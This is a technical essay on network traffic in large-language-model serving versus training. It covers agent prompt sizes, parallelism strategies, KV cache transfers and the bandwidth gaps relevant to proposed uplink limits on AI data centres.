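Coding agents send much longer prompts than people do, because an agent calls the model after every action and each call contains the whole history of the session plus the latest result. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) presents a benchmark that replays recorded agent sessions, built from an initial 393 sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code. In its runs with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf*, a competing benchmark, has shorter prompts, with a mean of about 27,000 tokens, and shorter answers, with a median of about 150. In both benchmarks, the model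 receives well over a hundred tokens for each one it generates.

The model has already processed most of this history in earlier calls. If the pod still has the KV cache from those calls, it needs to process only what is new. Quilici and colleagues measured a hit rate of about 92 per cent on one system under heavy load, and SemiAnalysis puts the theoretical maximum for the median request at 99.2 per cent.

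Caching lets a pod take in prompts faster than it can prefill them. If the pod finds a share h of each prompt in its cache, it spends only (1−h)i/P seconds on reading, but all i tokens may still cross the uplink. Its maximum intake therefore rises from P to P/(1−h) tokens per second. Suppose every request to the Llama pod matched the median AgentX request, and the pod found 99 per cent of each prompt in its cache. If such long prompts didn't slow its decoding, it would complete 13.6 requests per second, taking in 2.5 MB/s, about thirty times its normal ceiling of 85 KB/s, and sending out only 12 KB/s.

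Measured rates show the same effect. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T — GB300 NVL72 vs H200* gives 82,770 tokens per second per chip for agent sessions, more than seven times the best GB300 result with fixed-length prompts. At that rate, a full rack would process about six million tokens per second, which amounts to 12.7 MB/s of traffic, nearly all of it incoming.

Most of this traffic is avoidable. The history crosses the uplink again only because the software sends it in full with every call. A server inside the pod could store the text of open sessions and receive only what is added. That would need little storage, since 88,000 tokens take up 187 KB. In the Llama example, incoming traffic would fall from 2.5 MB/s to 25 KB/s.

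### Images, video and embeddings

Images are much larger than text. Scher and Thiergart worried that image, audio and video output might not fit within limits designed for text, and they were unsure how to solve the problem. Sarbakysh and Moskvin later measured the traffic from image generation on a small cluster of two servers, each with two A100 GPUs. One model generated a 1024 by 1024 pixel image every two seconds, and traffic reached about 700 KB/s, or 1.4 MB per image. That is roughly the size of such an image with lossless compression. A 500-token answer takes about 1 KB, so one image is as large as about 1,300 answers. Saving the images as JPEGs would make this ratio several times smaller.

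At the same rate per chip, a pod of 128 would send 22 to 45 MB/s, depending on whether all four GPUs or only two produced the images. This is more than a thousand times Scher and Thiergart's figure for text output, but thousands of times less than the gradient traffic of a Llama pod. A faster image model would send more.

Video needed less bandwidth than images. The test videos had 81 frames of 480 by 832 pixels and lasted about five seconds. Each would be 97 MB uncompressed, but at an ordinary streaming bitrate of two megabits per second it is 1.25 MB, slightly less than one of the images. A video also takes much more computation than an image, so the chips produce fewer files per hour. Sarbakysh and Moskvin saw longer pauses between bursts and less traffic overall.

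Prompts can also include pictures. A photograph of a few hundred kilobytes typically becomes around a thousand tokens, so it needs over a hundred times as many bytes per token as text. The operator could shrink photographs before they enter the pod, or convert them into tokens elsewhere. Converting them elsewhere doesn't reduce traffic if each token is sent as a full activation.

Embedding models need a different calculation because they read a passage and return a list of numbers representing its meaning, which search engines use to find related passages. A list of 4,096 numbers at two bytes each is 8 KB, about eight times as large as a 500-token passage. The pod does no decoding, so it always runs at prefill speed. A model with 8 billion weights should read about fifty times as fast as Llama 3.1 405B. On the same 128 GPUs, it would process about 4,000 passages per second, taking in 4 MB/s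 and sending out 33 MB/s. That output is still far smaller than the traffic between pipeline stages, which send a similar list of numbers for every token rather than once per passage.

### Where the factor of a million comes from

Scher and Thiergart calculate that gradient traffic for Llama 3.1 405B (131 GB/s) is about 1.5 million times prompt traffic (85 KB/s).

Let N be the number of weights. By the rule for dense models, a pod that achieves C operations per second and processes b tokens per training step sends C/(3b) bytes of gradients per second. In prefill, a token takes 2N operations, so the pod reads C/(2N) tokens per second. At 17 bits, or 2.125 bytes, those tokens amount to 1.06 × C/N bytes per second. If the chips work equally hard in both cases, C cancels out and the ratio of gradient traffic to token traffic is

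N ÷ (3.2b).

With 405 billion weights and 131,072 tokens per step, the ratio is about 970,000. A more intuitive calculation gives a similar figure. In each training step, a Llama pod sends almost three million bytes of gradients for every byte of text it takes in. The same chips process text three times as fast in prefill as in training, because they skip the backward pass, so the ratio falls to about one million.

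The published figure is higher because Meta's GPUs performed more operations per second in training than in inference. Reading 40,000 tokens per second takes about 250 trillion operations per second on each GPU, while Meta measured 400 trillion in training. The ratio of training to inference traffic is even larger in the outgoing direction, at almost 8 million, because decoding produces at most 17 KB/s while gradients leave the pod as fast as they arrive.

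For mixture-of-experts models, N stands for all the weights, including those that a given token doesn't use. The number of active weights cancels out of the ratio because it affects both kinds of traffic equally. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 128 pods, at about 740,000 tokens per pod in each step, the ratio would be about 680,000. The model is four times as large as Llama, but its batches are more than four times as large.

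Sarbakysh and Moskvin compare gradient traffic in training DeepSeek-R1 with inference traffic for the same model. For training, they assume a ten-second step, count gradients in both directions, and round the result down to 10^11 bytes per second. For inference, they assume 72 GPUs that each process 10,000 tokens per second at two bytes per token, which gives 1.4 MB/s, or roughly 10^6 bytes per second. The ratio of the rounded training figure to the rounded inference figure is 100,000. Without the rounding, and with gradients counted in one direction only, it is 93,000.

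This is about a tenth of the ratio for Llama, mostly because of the assumed step time. If the chips compute as fast in training as in inference, a ratio of 93,000 means that each pod processes about 2.4 million tokens per step. With forty such pods, the batch would already be as large as the largest ones for DeepSeek-V4. A run with more pods would have to give each of them fewer tokens per step, so its steps would be shorter and its gradient traffic higher. The estimate therefore fits a run on about 3,000 GPUs and understates the gap for larger runs.

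The ratio also depends on how an operator divides the chips, for the same reason. If Meta had trained Llama in two pods of 8,192 GPUs with the same total batch, each pod would have processed 8.4 million tokens per step. The gradient traffic per pod would still have been 130 GB/s, but a serving pod of that size could take in 64 times as much text, so the ratio would have been only about 15,000. The factor of a million applies to pods of roughly a hundred chips in a run with roughly a hundred pods.

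Differences in precision narrow the gap further. SemiAnalysis lists a GB300 chip at 15,000 trillion operations per second at four-bit precision, 5,000 at eight-bit and 2,500 at sixteen-bit. An operator who trains at eight or sixteen bits but serves at four could read text three to six times faster than the derivation assumes. Web packaging, repeated agent histories and images reduce the ratio by much larger factors, but the operator can avoid most of the packaging and repetition. For training, the derivation assumes a full exchange of two-byte gradients at every step, so any method that compresses gradients or sends them less often reduces the ratio proportionally.

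## Traffic among the chips that share one copy, in prefill and in decoding

The chips that share a copy of a model exchange megabytes of data for every token they process, even when they only serve users.

### Two all-reduces per layer

*Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard method of tensor parallelism. In the feed-forward part, each chip holds some columns of the first matrix and the matching rows of the second. Every chip starts with the token's full activation and multiplies it by its own columns, which gives a slice of the expanded list. It then multiplies that slice by its rows of the second matrix. The result is as long as a full activation, but it is only one chip's part of a sum, so the chips add their results together in an all-reduce. The attention part works the same way,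 so each layer needs two all-reduces, each carrying one activation per token.

Xu and colleagues turn this into a formula. For a model with L layers and activations of h numbers at b bytes each, split over t chips, each chip sends

(2L + 1) × n × h × b × 2(t−1)/t bytes

to process n tokens. The additional all-reduce comes at the start, where the chips also split the table that converts tokens into activations. The last factor is the cost of a ring all-reduce, as with gradients. A request with S tokens of input and D tokens of output has n = S + D − 1, because the model never needs to process the last token it writes. The full formula also has a small term for the scores that the model gives to each entry in its vocabulary when it chooses the next token.

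Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and activations of 16,384 numbers, or 33 KB at two bytes each. By the formula, each of eight chips sends 14.5 MB per token. The token itself takes up two bytes. The vocabulary scores add only 32 KB for each token of output.

Scher and Thiergart estimated that a pod of 128 GPUs running this model could read 40,000 tokens per second. With eight-way tensor parallelism, the GPUs in that pod would send one another 4.6 TB/s in total, or 36 GB/s each, while 85 KB/s of text came in over the uplink. The internal traffic would be more than fifty million times as large as the incoming text.

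### Message size and frequency

Xu and colleagues counted the all-reduces for single requests with 128 input tokens and 128 output tokens, using three small Llama models on a server with four H100 GPUs.

| Model | All-reduces in prefill | Total | All-reduces in decoding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57 of 786 KB | 44.8 MB | 7,239 of 6 KB | 44.5 MB |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65 of 1 MB | 68.2 MB | 8,255 of 8 KB | 67.6 MB |
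| Llama-2-13B | 81 of 1.3 MB | 106.2 MB | 10,287 of 10 KB | 105.3 MB |

Prefill takes a single pass, which also produces the first token of the answer, so decoding takes 127 more passes. Each decoding pass needs as many all-reduces as prefill, but the messages are 1/128 the size. Splitting the 8-billion-weight model over four chips instead of two changed neither the number of all-reduces nor their size.

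In the counts by Xu and colleagues, the total traffic for prefill and for decoding differs by less than one per cent. If we add the vocabulary scores, decoding sends 23 per cent more than prefill with two chips and 7 per cent more with four. These counts contradict the paper's claim that decoding dominates communication volume, which it bases on decoding needing 127 times as many operations. The paper's calculation for longer answers also fits equal traffic per token. Going from 128 to 512 tokens of output raised the total traffic about 2.5 times, and the number of tokens processed rose by the same factor, from 255 to 639.

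The split in traffic between the phases therefore depends on how many tokens each processes. A request with 4,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens causes about eight times as much tensor-parallel traffic in prefill as in decoding. Cached tokens cause none, because they don't go through the layers again. For the median AgentX request, a cache that holds 92 per cent of the prompt leaves about 7,000 tokens for prefill, still 17 times as many as in the answer.

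### Bandwidth and delay

Message size matters because every transfer includes a fixed delay while the chips start it and wait for one another, however little data they send. Singhania and colleagues model the time for a ring all-reduce over n chips as 2(n−1) of these delays, one after another, plus the time to move the data. More bandwidth therefore helps in prefill, where messages are large and most of the transfer time goes into moving data, but makes little difference in decoding, where messages are small and most of the transfer time is delay.

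Xu and colleagues tested what happens when the all-reduces have to cross the network between servers instead of using only the fast links inside one server. They ran Llama-3.2-3B on four GPUs in one server and then on eight GPUs in two servers, with a 50 GB/s network link for each GPU. The time to the first token fell from 90 to 30 milliseconds, but the time for each further token rose from 0.86 to 11.56 milliseconds. The time for the whole request rose from 210 to 1,520 milliseconds.

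Lack of bandwidth can't explain this slowdown. Each new token needs 57 all-reduces of 6 KB, and at 50 GB/s a chip can send its part of one in about 0.2 microseconds. The slowdown added almost 190 microseconds per all-reduce, some 900 times as long. Llama-2-13B took 18 milliseconds per token on the same eight GPUs, with 81 all-reduces of 10 KB. Including computation, it took about 220 microseconds per all-reduce, compared with about 200 for the smaller model, so message size hardly mattered.

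Other systems would probably slow down less, because Xu and colleagues switched off some of the serving software's optimizations to keep their measurements consistent and ran only one request at a time. The improvement in the time to the first token is also doubtful evidence about prefill. Doubling the number of chips can at most halve the computing time, so a threefold improvement must have another cause. Reading 128 tokens with such a small model should also take these GPUs no more than a few milliseconds.

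A longer prompt would put more load on the network. With 4,000 tokens, each all-reduce in the same model carries 25 MB, which takes about 0.9 milliseconds to send between the two servers. The 57 all-reduces in prefill would then take about 49 milliseconds to move data, and start-up delays of 190 microseconds each would add only 11 milliseconds.

Experiments that change the amount of data support this account of prefill. In *Communication Compression for Tensor Parallel LLM Inference*, Hansen-Palmus, Le and colleagues (2024) compressed activations from 16 bits per number to about four before sending them. On eight L4 GPUs with 64 GB/s links, compression cut the time to the first token from 1.07 to 0.52 seconds for two prompts of 128 tokens. On four A100 GPUs with 600 GB/s links, it raised the time from 0.09 to 0.15 seconds, because compressing the data took longer than sending it uncompressed.

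Singhania and colleagues shortened the communication delay in decoding without changing the links. They wrote a new all-reduce program in which servers exchange partial sums in pairs, with a different partner in each round. This takes five rounds for 32 servers, while a simple ring through their 128 GPUs would need 254 successive transfers. NVIDIA's standard software already has a faster method than the ring for large groups, but the new program was still up to 3.6 times as fast for messages between 256 KB and 2 MB. With it, Llama 3.1 405B finished a batch with long answers up to 1.72 times as fast.

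Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, argue that chip designers have given too little weight to delay. Before large language models, a single chip usually handled inference in data centres, and only training needed many chips with a fast network between them, so designers built those networks mainly for bandwidth. Ma and Patterson suggest layouts with fewer hops between chips, even if that lowers bandwidth somewhat. The seven-hop layout of Google's TPU 8i follows this suggestion. They also suggest that switches could add up partial results, and that a chip could use an earlier result when a message arrives late, if the answers remain good enough. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of the limits of decoding speed, describes hardware by its computing power, its memory and the delay when chips synchronize, and does not list link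 bandwidth among these properties.

### What batching changes

When a pod decodes many requests together, each all-reduce carries one activation per request. Messages are 128 KB in Llama 3.1 70B with eight requests, and 1 MB in the 405-billion-weight model with 32. The number of all-reduces per pass stays the same, so the requests share the start-up delays, but the bytes per token don't change.

Large batches therefore make decoding more like prefill. Mirzaei and Mitra (2026), in *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference*, measured this on eight A100 GPUs with batches of up to 128 requests. In small batches, most of the communication time was start-up delay, and adding requests hardly increased the total. In large batches, the time grew in proportion to the amount of data. They write that deployed services often fall between these extremes.

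Even in large batches, the GPUs reached only about 150 GB/s over their links in decoding, compared with about 250 GB/s in prefill. Mirzaei and Mitra compare both figures with the 600 GB/s that NVIDIA states for the links, but that number adds the two directions together. If their measurements count only one direction, prefill was close to the one-way limit of 300 GB/s. With all eight GPUs working on each layer, communication took almost 40 per cent of the time to the first token.

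A shorter delay should help less as batches grow, and Singhania and colleagues found that it did. On a mixed set of requests, their all-reduce program raised throughput by 12 to 36 per cent with up to 32 requests in progress at once, and by 4 to 9 per cent with up to 256.

Batching doesn't make any single answer faster, though. Each new token in Llama 3.1 405B needs 253 all-reduces, and each layer has to wait for the one before it. If an all-reduce took 10 microseconds, communication alone would take 2.5 milliseconds per token and limit each user to about 400 tokens per second. If it took 200 microseconds, as on Xu and colleagues' two servers, the limit would be about 20 tokens per second.

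### Pipeline parallelism in serving

A pipeline sends much less data. For p stages, Xu and colleagues give the total as

(p−1) × 2 × n × h × b bytes.

The factor of two comes from their observation that vLLM, a widely used serving program, sends two lists of numbers per token across each boundary. They identify these as keys and values, but a chip has no reason to send those on, since the next stage has different layers and computes its own. This model's keys and values are also shorter than the lists they measured. The second list is more likely the running sum to which each layer adds its result. Narayanan and colleagues count one activation per token at each boundary, which is the minimum needed.

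For Llama 3.1 405B, that minimum is 33 KB per token, less than 1/400 of what each chip sends in tensor parallelism. A pipeline between two servers also needs one transfer per token in each pass, instead of hundreds of all-reduces. If each server splits its layers over eight GPUs, each GPU can send an eighth of the activation through its own network link, and the receiving GPUs can reassemble it over their fast internal links. Narayanan and colleagues use this method in training.

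The disadvantage of a pipeline is that it can't speed up a single token, which has to pass through all the stages in turn. Several requests can be in different stages at once, but in decoding this means splitting the batch. A chip needs almost as long for half a batch as for a whole one because it still has to read all its weights. In Singhania and colleagues' matrix test, halving the batch cut the time by only 7 per cent, while halving the matrix cut it by 41 per cent.

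The best method therefore depends on the phase. Mirzaei and Mitra compared four ways of dividing a model with 14 billion weights over eight GPUs, from eight pipeline stages to eight-way tensor parallelism. With prompts of 1,000 tokens and a batch of 128, eight pipeline stages gave the shortest time to the first token, and tensor parallelism gave the shortest time for each further token. Mixtures of the two fell in between. Singhania and colleagues ran larger models over several servers and found the same pattern. Pipelines between servers did best for many long prompts with short answers, while tensor parallelism did best for long answers, despite its heavier traffic.

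Xu and colleagues found that adding pipeline stages lengthened the time to the first token, from 430 milliseconds with two stages to 1,110 with four. They sent only one short request at a time, so all but one of the stages were idle at any moment and a longer pipeline had no advantage. Their finding therefore doesn't contradict the other results.

### Expert parallelism and the speed of decoding

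For expert parallelism, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *Communicate the Change*, calculate the traffic between servers, to the experts and back, as

2 × L × n × h × b × m bytes,

where L is now the number of layers with experts and m is the average number of other servers that a token has to reach. Their formula counts one transfer per server, even if several of the token's experts are there, and leaves out traffic within servers.

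For DeepSeek-V3 on four servers with eight GPUs each, this gives 5 MB of traffic per token if every token has to reach the three other servers. A prompt of 131,072 tokens causes 654 GB of traffic, although its text is only about 280 KB. With a 50 GB/s network link per GPU, the transfers take at least 0.41 seconds.

This is less demanding than tensor parallelism in Llama 3.1 405B, because the 5 MB is the total for all 32 GPUs, while each of Llama's eight GPUs sends 14.5 MB. The traffic per token also stops growing once the group is large, since a token with eight experts can't be sent to more than eight servers. Operators can therefore spread experts over more chips than they can split layers across. According to *ASAP* (2026), a paper on prefill for such models, tensor parallelism is generally kept within eight chips because of its traffic, while DeepSeek-V3's experts are typically spread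 over 32.

Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, worked out how link speed limits decoding. They assume that each chip holds one expert and processes about 32 tokens at a time. Each activation has about 7,000 numbers and goes to nine experts, eight that the model selects and one that every token uses. It takes one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back. The data for one layer is therefore

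(1 + 2) × 32 × 9 × 7,000 = 6.05 million bytes,

which takes 121 microseconds at 50 GB/s. To keep the chips busy, the software works on two batches in alternation, computing one while it sends the other. In the best case, communication takes all the time and a layer needs twice 121 microseconds. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, so each token takes at least 14.8 milliseconds, and no user can receive more than about 67 tokens per second.

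For a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs with 900 GB/s links, the same calculation gives 6.7 microseconds per exchange, 0.82 milliseconds per token and about 1,200 tokens per second. Zhao and colleagues stress that this figure is theoretical. It leaves out start-up delay, which matters much more when an exchange takes 6.7 microseconds than when it takes 121. Each layer needs four transfers, one in each direction for each of the two batches. If every transfer took another 5 microseconds to start, a token would need 2 milliseconds and the limit would fall to about 490 tokens per second.

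Users of DeepSeek's own service received 20 to 22 tokens per second in early 2025, well below even the lower limit. Decoding can be much faster when all the traffic stays on fast links. SemiAnalysis reports up to 500 tokens per second per user for GLM-5, a model with 744 billion weights, on a single server with B200 GPUs. The test software combines all the decoding steps into one continuously running program, which reduces the delays between them.

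DeepSeek has since published a rule for how much bandwidth large batches need. In *DeepSeek-V4*, each pairing of a token with an expert takes 6 × h × d operations and 3 × h bytes of communication, where h is the length of the activation and d is the length of the expert's internal list. Dividing the operations by the bytes gives 2d operations per byte, or 6,144 for V4-Pro. Communication can therefore overlap with computation without adding time if a chip has 1 GB/s of bandwidth for every 6.1 trillion operations per second. More bandwidth than that brings little benefit.

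A GB300 chip working at its full eight-bit speed of 5,000 trillion operations per second would need about 810 GB/s of bandwidth. The links in a Blackwell rack are just fast enough, but an ordinary 50 GB/s network link would support only 6 per cent of that speed. The software must also overlap communication with computation, so that the chip doesn't sit idle while data arrives. DeepSeek's program starts computing with the first few experts as soon as their data arrives, while data for the next ones is still in transit. This made inference 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as with comparable programs that run communication and computation separately.

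Liu and colleagues measured how much sending less data speeds up prefill and decoding. They modified Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small mixture-of-experts model, so that chips mostly send compressed changes from an earlier layer's activation. On 32 H100 GPUs in four servers, this cut the traffic between servers by 58 per cent but lowered benchmark scores by 3.8 percentage points. With 128 requests per GPU, prefill took 23 per cent less time and decoding only 7 per cent less. Before the change, communication took up only 11 of the 40 milliseconds in each decoding step. With 512 requests per GPU, the gain in decoding rose to 11 per cent, which is consistent with bandwidth mattering more for larger batches.

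Communication software also handles prefill and decoding differently. *Relay Buffer Independent Communication over Pooled HBM for Efficient MoE Inference* (2026) describes separate schedules for expert traffic on Huawei's Ascend chips. The prefill schedule allows more time for planning, since that time can be spread over many tokens, while the decoding schedule minimizes coordination.

### The same traffic in training

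Training adds a backward pass, in which tensor parallelism needs two more all-reduces per layer. These carry gradients of the activations, which are as large as the activations. Per token and layer, Narayanan and colleagues' formula for training gives exactly twice the traffic of Xu and colleagues' formula for inference. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is 29 MB per token and chip in training, compared with 14.5 MB in inference. Pipeline and expert traffic also double, because gradients travel back along the same routes as the activations.

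Many training runs also save memory by discarding activations after the forward pass and recomputing them during the backward pass. This repeats the forward pass's all-reduces, which raises tensor-parallel traffic to about three times that of inference.

Training loses this small lead when traffic is measured per second. A token takes three times as much arithmetic in training as in prefill but causes only twice as much tensor-parallel traffic, so chips that compute equally fast send 1.5 times as much data per second in prefill as in training. With recomputation, the factor is still about 1.3. Meta's GPUs computed faster in training than in inference, which makes the two rates almost equal. The table compares a pod of 128 GPUs in each kind of work, using Meta's speeds for Llama 3.1 405B and eight-way tensor parallelism.

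| Work | Tokens per second | Tensor-parallel traffic inside the pod | Traffic sent or received over the uplink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, one of 128 copies | 21,000 | 4.9 TB/s | 130 GB/s each way |
| Prefill | 40,000 | 4.6 TB/s | 85 KB/s in |
| Decoding | 8,000 | 0.9 TB/s | 17 KB/s out |

Inside the pod, training sends only 5 per cent more data than prefill and about five times as much as decoding. A cap on the bandwidth between individual chips, which US export rules once imposed, would therefore slow prefill about as much as training. Decoding still needs a fast network, because its small messages must arrive with little delay.

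## Larger transfers in serving: attention caches and model weights

KV caches and model weights are far larger than the text of prompts and answers. The KV cache has to cross the pods' uplinks when one pod processes a prompt and another generates the answer, and all of a model's weights have to cross a pod's uplink when an operator loads the model into that pod.

### Why operators separate prefill from decoding

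Reading a long prompt takes much longer than writing one token. If the same chips do both, everyone receiving an answer has to wait whenever a new prompt joins the batch, and the new prompt also takes longer. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured this slowdown in *DistServe*, on an A100 GPU with a model of 13 billion weights, prompts of 512 tokens and answers of 64. They set limits on the wait for the first token and for each later one, and required 90 per cent of requests to meet them. A GPU that did both phases could handle 1.6 requests per second, one that did only prefill 5.6, and one that did only decoding 10. Two GPUs for prefill and one for decoding should therefore handle 10 requests per second, or 3.3 per GPU, about twice the rate of a GPU that does both.

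An operator can reduce the conflict without separating the phases by cutting a long prompt into chunks and processing each chunk alongside the decoding batch. Zhong and colleagues argue that this only shortens one delay by lengthening the other. Chunking also makes the chip reread the cache of all earlier chunks for every new chunk. Using a separate group of chips for each phase avoids both problems and lets each group use the kind of parallelism that suits its phase.

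The arrangement has since become common. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University and Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi chatbot, calls it the standard architecture for large-scale serving. Zhao and colleagues write that DeepSeek uses it in production. *ARK* (2026) also lists Kimi's serving system, Mooncake, and two newer software projects built around the idea, llm-d and NVIDIA's Dynamo. For its latest model, DeepSeek has added a third group of chips that only processes images.

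### The size of a KV cache

Attention runs in several parallel parts, called heads, and in most current models a group of heads shares one set of keys and values. Each such set counts as one key-value head. For every token, the cache takes up

2 × layers × key-value heads × head width × bytes per number.

Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, each with eight key-value heads that are 128 numbers wide. Storing a key and a value for every head at two bytes per number takes 516,096 bytes per token, about 240,000 times the 17 bits of the token itself.

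DeepSeek-V3 instead stores one compressed list of numbers per layer, which all heads share. The list has 512 numbers for the content and 64 for the token's position. With 61 layers and two bytes per number, the cache takes 61 × (512 + 64) × 2 = 70,272 bytes per token, as *KV-LTM* (2026) derives. Using one byte per number would halve this.

Long prompts produce large caches. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) puts the cache of a 128,000-token prompt in Llama 3.1 405B at 66 GB. A 50 GB/s network link can carry that in 1.3 seconds. Under the 1 Mb/s uplink limit that Scher and Thiergart propose, sending the cache would take six days, while sending the prompt's text would take about two seconds.

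### What happens to the gap when caches cross the uplink

Suppose a pod of 128 GPUs does nothing but prefill for Llama 3.1 405B and sends every cache to another pod. At 40,000 tokens per second and 516,096 bytes of cache per token, it sends about 20.6 GB/s. In training, the same pod would send 131 GB/s of gradients, only about six times as much. Text still enters the pod at 85 KB/s.

The decoding pod may receive even more. If each request has 4,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, a pod that generates 8,000 tokens per second finishes 16 requests per second. It must receive the caches for 64,000 prompt tokens per second, which is 33 GB/s, or a quarter of the gradient traffic.

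Models with smaller caches don't necessarily generate less traffic, because they often process input faster too. DeepSeek-V3 needs less than a seventh of Llama's cache space per token. But in the LMSYS test, eight H100s running it processed 52,300 input tokens per second. At that rate, 128 H100s would produce 59 GB/s of cache at two bytes per number. Sarbakysh and Moskvin roughly estimated gradient traffic for the closely related R1 at 134 GB/s each way, little more than twice as much. *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference* (2026) points out that smaller caches let a system serve more requests, which increases the number of transfers the same link must carry.

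Serving agents can take more bandwidth per GPU than exchanging gradients does in training. The prefill chips compute only what is new in each call, but a decoding chip that doesn't hold the session's history needs the whole cache. Yoon and Yu (2026), in *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving*, studied recorded coding sessions in which the median call had a context of 66,700 tokens, about 1,100 of them new. They measured prefill times for Llama 3.1 70B on four H100s and calculated the bandwidth needed to send the complete cache in the time it takes to process the new tokens. The median was 28.6 GB/s per GPU, compared with an average of 1 GB/s of gradients per GPU in training Llama 3.1 405B.

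According to Yoon and Yu, two real services, Mooncake and DeepSeek, choose a decoding server by its current load at every turn and send it the full cache. In production data from one application at Alibaba, Yoon and Yu found that sending the cache typically took about 1.1 times as long as the prefill.

The millionfold difference between training and serving therefore depends on where the operator draws the boundary of a pod. It holds if both phases of a request stay inside the pod, along with any cache that later requests reuse.

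### Hybrid attention and transfers between data centres

Many newer models use full attention in only some of their layers. The other layers may attend only to a limited span of recent tokens (sliding-window attention) or compress all earlier tokens into a fixed-size state (linear attention). Only full-attention layers produce a cache that grows with the prompt.

*Prefill-as-a-Service* measured how fast servers with eight H200 GPUs produce cache data for six models. The last column of the table scales the results to a pod of 128 GPUs that only does prefill.

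| Model | Layers with full attention | Cache output at 32K tokens (Gb/s per 8 GPUs) | At 128K tokens (Gb/s per 8 GPUs) | Pod of 128 at 32K tokens (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | all | 59.9 | 47.8 | 120 |
| Qwen3-235B | all | 33.4 | 21.5 | 67 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | one in four | 8.3 | 7.5 | 17 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | one in six | 4.7 | 4.7 | 9 |
| Kimi Linear | one in four | 3.9 | 4.9 | 8 |
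| Ring-2.5-1T | one in eight | 2.6 | 1.5 | 5 |

A pod running MiniMax-M2.5 would send almost as much data as a Llama pod in training. The hybrid models send 4 to 23 times less than the two models with full attention throughout. For several models, the data rate falls as prompts get longer, because full attention's computation grows with the square of the prompt's length while the cache grows only linearly.

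Moonshot's researchers conclude that hybrid models make it practical to do prefill in one data centre and decoding in another. They examined a system with 32 H200s for prefill in one cluster and 64 slower H20s in another, joined by a connection of about 100 Gb/s. The H20s handled all the decoding and the prefill of short prompts. The model was an internal hybrid with a trillion weights, and the average prompt had about 27,000 tokens.

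Only prompts with more than 19,400 uncached tokens went to the H200s. Short prompts are poor candidates because the fixed-size states must be sent too. A prompt of 1,000 tokens produces 200 MB of data in this model, while one of 32,000 tokens produces 735 MB, less than four times as much. With this threshold, half the requests went to the remote cluster, and the connection carried an average of 13 Gb/s. Both figures were calculated from measured speeds, not measured in a running service.

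A rate of 13 Gb/s (1.6 GB/s) is modest for a data centre, but it is 13,000 times what a 1 Mb/s limit would allow. The prompts behind this traffic arrive at 1.6 requests per second with about 44,000 tokens each, which is only 150 KB/s of text. The caches are therefore about 11,000 times as large as the prompts.

DeepSeek has compressed the cache much further. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that, at a context of a million tokens, its cache is about 2 per cent as large as that of a common design with eight key-value heads. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a successor to the smaller V4 model that needs 890 bytes of cache per token, plus a bounded amount for the most recent tokens. Its layers share cached data, and most of the cached numbers take up half a byte each.

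Even 890 bytes of cache per token is about 420 times the size of the token. The model also processes tokens quickly, because it uses only 8 billion weights per token in prefill. If each of 128 H100s did as many operations per second as Meta's did in training, and the arithmetic for attention were negligible, together they would process 3.2 million tokens per second and produce almost 3 GB/s of cache. An uplink limit designed for text would still block this transfer.

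### Shared cache storage

Even operators who don't separate the phases move caches, because they save them for later requests. The chips' memory is too small to hold the caches for every open session, so many services write them to a shared store of solid-state drives and read them back when a session continues.

*DualPath* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how this becomes the bottleneck for agents. In one set of sessions from DeepSeek's systems, an agent called the model 157 times on average. The average context was 32,700 tokens and each call added only 429, so almost 99 per cent of what the model needed was already in the store. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the prefill chips had to load about 22 GB for every 10^15 operations. Eight GPUs working at 400 trillion operations per second each would therefore need about 70 GB/s, but each server in the study had only one 50 GB/s storage link.

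The prefill servers' storage links were full while the decoding servers' links were mostly idle. Wu and colleagues therefore loaded some of the caches through the decoding servers and passed them on over the faster network between GPUs. This raised throughput by up to 1.87 times in batch work, which confirms that the storage links had been limiting the chips.

If the store is outside the pod, all of this crosses the uplink. Sixteen such servers, with 128 GPUs, could take in 800 GB/s, six times the gradient traffic of a Llama pod. The pod would write only about one byte to the store for every 54 it reads, because each call reads the cache of about 32,700 tokens and adds about 600, including both the new input and the answer.

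### What it costs to keep a request inside one pod

An operator who cannot send caches over the uplink can still separate prefill from decoding by dividing the chips within each pod between the two phases. Zhong and colleagues did almost the same thing within servers. Their test cluster had only 25 Gb/s between servers, so they put the prefill and decoding chips for the same layers in the same server, where the cache could travel over NVLink. Their system still handled up to 7.4 times as many requests as the existing systems they compared it with, within the same limits on waiting time.

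To do this, a pod must be large enough to hold two copies of the weights, one for each phase. Zhong and colleagues note that two copies of a model with 175 billion weights don't fit into a server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs. A pod of 128 GPUs or a full Rubin rack can hold two copies of most current models. In SemiAnalysis's GB300 test, 24 GPUs for prefill and 8 for decoding were enough to serve DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

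Dividing a pod also means that each phase must run a whole number of copies of the model, which could leave some chips underused. The loss is probably small. Moonshot's comparison system, a single cluster of 96 H20s, worked best with nine servers for prefill and three for decoding. A pod of 16 servers could have the same ratio with twelve and four. The operator can also switch servers between phases when demand changes, as long as all the chips are of the same type.

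Mixing types of chip is harder within a pod, so here the operator does lose some throughput. Manufacturers have begun to design separate chips for the two phases, with fast arithmetic for prefill and fast memory for decoding. In Moonshot's calculation, the combination of H200s and H20s had 54 per cent higher throughput than 96 H20s. Much of that gain came from using more expensive chips, and at equal cost it was about 15 per cent. An operator could avoid even this loss by building pods that contain both types.

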